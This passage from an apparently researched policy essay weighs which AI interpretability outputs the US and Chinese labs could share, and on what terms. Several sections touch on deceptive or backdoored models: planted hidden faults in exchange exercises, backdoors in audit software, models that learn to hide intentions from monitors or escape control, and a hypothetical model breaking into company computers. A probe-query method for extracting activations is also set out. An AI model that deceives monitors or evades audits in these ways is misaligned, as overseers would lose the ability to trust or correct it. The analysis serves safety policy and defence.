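| Gain from investments | Anthropic's backing of Goodfire | Indirect |

Commercial interests are a reason for secrecy as often as for publication. A customer who needs explanations will pay for tools that work on Claude, and Anthropic can sell those without publishing anything. Recruitment and reputation explain the pattern of releases better. Researchers generally want other people to see their work, and a laboratory that forbade publication would probably find it harder to hire them. In his essay, Amodei appeals to both motives by describing interpretability as a problem of great importance for humanity and mentioning that his company is hiring.

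Anthropic's investment in Goodfire also gives it a financial interest in the field. If more companies decide they need interpretability, its stake becomes more valuable, even if Goodfire's customer is OpenAI. Amodei thanks Goodfire's chief scientist, McGrath, for comments on a draft of the essay. None of this shows that the stated reasons are insincere, but the investment does mean that Anthropic has less to lose by publishing than a company with nothing to gain from the field's growth.

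Participants in the 2023 debate also disagreed about whether Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to help make Claude more capable. One argued that teams inside a company rarely escape its overall aims for long. Another thought the team chose its own research and that any influence came mostly through hiring and culture. The first then described a subtler pressure, in which people want to do work that excites their colleagues, who at an AI company are excited by better models. Neither offered evidence from inside the team. The team's published work since then has mostly concerned understanding, audits and monitoring. This favours the second view, but Anthropic would be least likely to publish the kind of finding that made Claude much cheaper to train.

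Published interpretability research has helped capabilities only a little, but this is limited evidence about the research as a whole, because companies choose what to publish and have good commercial reasons to keep the most profitable findings secret. This selection makes the research look safer than it is. It also makes published papers less useful to rivals, because developers can first remove whatever they most want to keep. As interpretability becomes more commercially valuable, companies will have stronger reasons to withhold findings, even if they don't think openness is dangerous.

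## Which interpretability outputs could be shared with a rival at low risk?

Rival countries run four risks when they cooperate on AI safety research, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025):

1. The research could advance the global frontier by making the most capable models more capable, including in dangerous ways.
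2. It could advance the rival in particular and so narrow the leader's advantage.
3. It could expose sensitive information.
4. It could create openings for harm, for example if a collaborator planted a hidden flaw in shared software.

Who gains from a shared method depends on who already has it. If two laboratories jointly discover a method that cuts training costs by 2 per cent, both gain and the gap between them stays about the same. But if one laboratory has used the method for a year before sharing it, only the recipient gains. Sharing finished interpretability work is usually like the second case.

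Bucknall and colleagues use "sensitive information" mainly to mean secrets about other strategic technologies. For instance, a joint study of how AI could attack a country's computer networks might require details of those networks. Interpretability research rarely involves such secrets, but it can expose a developer's trade secrets, so the ratings below cover those too.

Bucknall and colleagues apply their test to four areas of research. They judge two of them easier for rivals: verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and protocols (shared written procedures). A check can be limited to facts that both sides already know, and a protocol mostly records existing knowledge. Shared infrastructure is harder because a rival can use general-purpose software and computing power for other purposes. Evaluations are harder because testers try to get a model's best performance on dangerous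 tasks, and their techniques can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" helps testers find out what it can do, and some developers now build the instruction into their products.

They don't rate interpretability, though they cite NNsight, an interpretability code package, as an example of infrastructure. They also leave the benefits of cooperation in each area to later research. The ratings here therefore come from applying their test and are not their conclusions.

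### Rating the outputs

Each risk rating below reflects the most serious of the four risks. The safety benefit is how much an output would help the recipient make its own models safer, or help either side judge the other's models. "Method papers" are papers on how to examine a model, while papers on using interpretability to train one count as training recipes. The last column shows whether the risk rating is based on published results or only on reasoning.

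| Output | Risk | Safety benefit | Main reason | Basis for the risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method papers | Low | High | They work on any model and disclose almost nothing about the developer's own, though a few have helped others design faster models | Evidence |
| Code | Low | Moderate | It saves a rival some engineering time on methods it can already read about | Reasoning |
| Tools for open-weight models | Low | Moderate | Anyone can already examine these models, and fine-tuning already removes their safeguards cheaply | Evidence |
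| Written findings on closed models | Low to moderate | High | A rival learns about abilities and faults but rarely how to reproduce them | Reasoning |
| Feature lists with examples | Low with public texts, high with private ones | Low | Nobody has used such a list to confirm a hidden fact about training data, but private examples would disclose some of that data directly | Reasoning |
| Dictionaries and probes for closed models | Moderate | Very low | The files contain the model's exact width, and a rival can't run them without the model's activations | Evidence for the leak, reasoning for the harm |
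| Raw activations from closed models | High | Moderate | A rival could train its own tools on them and perhaps recover the text behind them | Mostly reasoning, since the demonstrated recovery of exact text also needs the weights |
| Training recipes | Moderate | Moderate | They work directly on a rival's models and sometimes improve performance | Evidence, mostly from small models |

The safest outputs to share are also among the most useful. A method paper helps a Chinese laboratory examine its own models. A dictionary for Claude would reveal Claude's width but wouldn't help the laboratory make its own models safer, so developers have little reason to share dictionaries for closed models, even if the harm would be small. Deciding whether to share raw activations is harder, because researchers could learn a lot from them. Releasing a natural language autoencoder for a closed model would be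 much worse than releasing anything in the table, because the autoencoder contains a modified copy of the model.

Written findings vary the most in risk. If a developer reports that its model recognises safety tests, a rival can check its own models for the same problem. If it reports that its monitors miss a certain kind of request, it also tells attackers how to get past them. The developer of a closed model can remove most of that risk by fixing the weakness before reporting it, but this isn't possible for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use.

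Even a tool for an open-weight model could expose information about private training data. He et al. compare five sets of released dictionaries and list the training text for three of them, Google's two Gemma Scope releases and Alibaba's Qwen-Scope, as proprietary. Qwen-Scope's text was a sample of Alibaba's own pretraining data, which largely removes the usual doubt about whether features reflect the model's data or the dictionary's. Nobody has shown that a reader could work out anything about that data from the features, but a developer can easily avoid the risk by training dictionaries on public text. He et al. trained theirs on FineWeb-Edu, which also lets other researchers repeat the work.

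Code carries a risk that papers don't, because the recipient runs it. Installing a rival's library on the computers that hold a laboratory's model weights is a serious security risk unless the laboratory checks the library first. Either laboratory faces this risk when it uses the other's code, and the risk is easier to manage when the code is public and many people inspect it.

### What the two countries already share

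American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety papers since 2017, though most of the Americans' papers on the subject have no foreign co-authors.

Much of the exchange in interpretability happens through public releases. Llama Scope, a set of dictionaries from researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, covers every layer of an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. It lists each model's hidden dimension and number of layers, such as 5,120 and 64 for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, but anyone could also read these numbers from the weights.

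American tools also reach Chinese developers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey demonstrated their improved Jacobian lens on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. The original lens averages its measurements over many positions in a text, some of which are very noisy. The new version sorts activations into clusters, fits a correction matrix to each, and learns which clusters to ignore. Alibaba can now download a working lens for its own model and the code to make more. The release came from an Anthropic fellowship programme in October 2026, a month after Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had measured.

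Independent researchers can compare the two countries' tools directly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests 44 released dictionaries for Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 models, and six from Qwen-Scope, on the same public collection of Wikipedia articles. The comparison also revealed that Alibaba had excluded unusually large activations when training its dictionaries without specifying the cut-off, so outsiders can't reproduce its procedure exactly. A developer could supply a missing number like this with almost no downside, which would make it a good subject for a technical exchange.

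Developers in both countries have even used interpretability on the same fault. Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's habit of answering in the wrong language to badly translated training examples. Deng and colleagues studied the same habit in other models and found that the feature for Chinese grew stronger over the few tokens before a model unexpectedly switched to Chinese. They then added a penalty to fine-tuning. In simplified form, the loss is:

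$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}} + \lambda \sum_{s} \max\big(0,\; f_s(x) - \alpha_s\big)$$

Here $f_s(x)$ is the strength of a Chinese-language feature on text in another language, before the encoder replaces negative values with zero, and $\alpha_s$ is its usual strength on such text. The penalty applies only when the feature is stronger than usual. The share of answers with unwanted Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

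Another of their experiments is a good test of the "moderate" rating for training recipes. Models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text, but this happens too rarely for reinforcement learning to correct it well. The team found features that caused the repetition but couldn't just suppress them, because the same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat something. Instead, they amplified the features in one answer from each group to make it repetitive, so that training could penalise it.

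Endless repetition fell much faster than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The 30-billion-parameter model's score on a multilingual test of school mathematics rose from 76.6 to 82.4, compared with 77.6 after ordinary training. Scores on some other tests fell slightly, and the team doesn't claim a general improvement. This is still a capability externality, and a Chinese company has published the method for anyone to use, including American laboratories.

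American developers could also use the team's work on safety training. The researchers looked for safety-related features that were rarely active on existing training examples and generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 real and 4,000 generated examples responded correctly to 77.75 per cent of a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. The figure was 71.75 per cent with 8,000 real examples and 78.75 per cent with 120,000. If Alibaba had kept this method private, American developers would have lost a way to make models safer with fewer real examples.

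### Sharing with less exposure

The simplest way to cooperate without exposing a closed model is to work on open-weight models that both sides can download. Suppose an American lab trains a hidden fault into a copy of gpt-oss and a Chinese lab does the same with a Qwen model. They exchange the altered models, and each side searches for the other's fault with its own tools. Each would learn how well the other's methods work, and neither would need to hand over its tools or discuss its best model.

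However, such an exercise reveals nothing about either side's closed models. Methods that find a planted fault may miss one that arises naturally, and a laboratory could hold back its best tools. Some findings about open models are also unsafe to publish because they could help people remove the models' safeguards.

A developer could instead keep a closed model on its own servers and let a rival send requests that return only the results of an interpretability tool. The risk depends on what the rival can choose. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation $h$ by the matching weight in a list $w$ and adds up the results. Suppose the hidden dimension is 2 and the rival can submit its own probes. If it sends (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back 3 and −1, it knows that $h$ is (3, −1). With a hidden dimension of 4,096, it would need 4,096 probes to recover the whole activation for one token.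 It would also learn the hidden dimension immediately, because the server could accept only lists of the right length.

Returning "yes" or "no" instead of a score would slow the rival down but not stop it. If the rival can choose the threshold, each answer halves the range in which a coordinate can lie. Ten answers narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000, so recovering all 4,096 coordinates to that precision takes about 41,000 queries. A careful developer would therefore choose a few probes itself, let the rival supply only the prompts, and limit how many prompts it can submit.

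That protects the model but makes the results less useful, since the rival can look only for concepts the developer has selected. The rival also can't tell whether the server is running the model that customers use, or whether the developer has altered the answers. Some researchers are developing audits that outsiders can verify, which Bucknall and colleagues classify as verification, but these methods are still immature. The rival might also want to keep its test prompts private, and early experiments suggest that a secure testing environment can protect them.

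A third party that both sides trust could solve part of this problem by running agreed tools on both countries' models and reporting only agreed results. OpenAI's outside assessors already do something similar for one company. Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent from arms control, the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The aircraft carried only certified sensors with a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Similarly, before an audit, a developer could inspect the auditor's code and agree on how much detail the results would include.

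Just as a sensor with limited resolution misses fine detail, an audit restricted to agreed concepts would miss a hidden aim that nobody had thought to list. The developer that built the tools might also plant a backdoor to let its own models pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification software in public and paying people who find flaws, which would make such a backdoor harder to plant. But the auditor would still hold secrets from several developers, making it an attractive target for spies. The arrangement would also last only as long as both governments wanted it to. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, and Russia left the following year.

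### The weapon-lock precedent

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, citing Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article *Keep your enemies safer*, give two reasons why this was possible. Both countries saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without disclosing sensitive information about the weapons.

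Methods for examining models meet both conditions fairly well. An AI system that escapes its developer's control can attack computers in other countries, so American developers benefit if Chinese developers detect deception in their own models early. The equations for a sparse autoencoder also fit on half a page and contain no information about Claude or Gemini. The precedent does not support sharing a closed model's dictionaries or activations, because these disclose information about the model they came from.

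The lock analogy is weaker for interpretability methods that make models perform better, because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Training recipes are the clearest case, so the lock precedent is a poor argument for sharing them.

Locks are also much easier to test than interpretability tools. Engineers can try to arm a weapon without the code, but a laboratory whose tools find no sign of deception can't be sure that there is none. If it trusted the result too much, it might release a dangerous model that it would otherwise have held back. Locks can have a similar effect, since a government that trusts them may keep more weapons ready to use, but its trust has a better basis. A developer that shares an interpretability method should therefore also share what it knows about the method's failures.

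Companies and academics have already published most interpretability methods, so no government can control a rival's access to them the way the American government could control Soviet access to its lock designs. A deliberate decision to share would therefore do less good or harm than it did in the 1960s. It would mostly add things that papers tend to leave out, such as failed experiments, practical advice and answers to questions.

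### The case against sharing

The main objection is that the United States leads in AI and should do nothing to reduce that lead. In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and said it was the reason Beijing was interested in discussing safeguards (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If Bessent is right, help that narrowed the gap could also make China less willing to negotiate.

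As far as the public record shows, interpretability has contributed little to capabilities so far, but small contributions add up. A rival that reads 50 papers may benefit from three of them, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.

Opponents can also point to the distillation campaigns. Companies that used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude are unlikely to keep a promise to use shared work only for safety, and Anthropic would have no practical way to enforce it. Alibaba's own release has the same problem. Deng and colleagues concede that interpretability research lacks adequate safeguards against misuse. They forbid several uses of their tools and threaten to withdraw permission from violators, but they can't withdraw the files.

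The same terms forbid using the tools to produce content that violates "socialist core values". This raises a different worry, that interpretability makes models easier to control for any purpose. A developer that can suppress a feature for unwanted Chinese text could try the same with a feature for a banned political subject. People who see censorship as a serious harm have reason to object to helping with this, even if the help doesn't affect the race for better models.

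Unlike publication, a private exchange between two laboratories prevents other researchers from checking or using what is shared, and American participants may have to consult sanctions and export-control lists first.

These objections are strong enough to rule out sharing raw activations and closed-model dictionaries, which would help a rival's safety work too little to justify the risk. They also call for caution about unpublished training recipes, but they are much weaker against sharing methods for examining models. An American laboratory can't keep a published method from Chinese readers, so to withhold its methods from them it would have to stop publishing them altogether. American academics and outside auditors would then lose access to new methods too, while Chinese laboratories would keep the ones they already have. Ending publication would also do little to prevent censorship, which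 doesn't depend on the newest tools.

The decision is harder for unpublished warnings. Suppose Anthropic found that a common training practice taught models to hide their intentions from monitors. A Chinese rival that didn't know this might build a model that deceived its developers, and the damage might spread beyond China. The rival would have little reason to want such a model, so the warning would be useful to it mainly for safety. Sharing the warning privately seems justified even if the rival gives nothing in return, provided the warning doesn't include the rest of the training method.

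### Official talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, around the time of Xi's visit to Washington, the governments held a new dialogue, as Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

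At that summit, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where China uses "AI". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details.

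Bessent gave more details of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

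Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders planned to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

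None of these announcements mentions interpretability. The closest item is the exchange of testing practices, which Bucknall and colleagues would put among the harder areas for rivals. Developers can test whether a model recognises a test by looking for signs of this in its activations, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6. This method may be easier to share than other parts of testing, because explaining it wouldn't require developers to disclose their techniques for getting a model's best performance on dangerous tasks.

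Interpretability could also make the incident channel more useful. If a Chinese model broke into an American company's computers, American officials would want to know whether it had made a mistake or had knowingly ignored its instructions. The model's developer could investigate with its own tools and send a written explanation, without sending activations or dictionaries. The Americans would have to take the explanation largely on trust, but it would give them more information than an alert alone. Bucknall and colleagues class incident-reporting standards as protocols, one of the two areas they consider easier. Such a standard could specify what an explanation should cover.

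Researchers don't need to wait for the governments to settle this. Ruwitch (2026), in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, describes an informal network of dialogues in which American and Chinese experts discuss the dangers of AI at think tanks and universities. At an earlier meeting of this kind, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a promising subject for cooperation. Such a group could start comparing interpretability methods on Gemma and Qwen models now, because both countries' researchers already have the weights and most of the tools.
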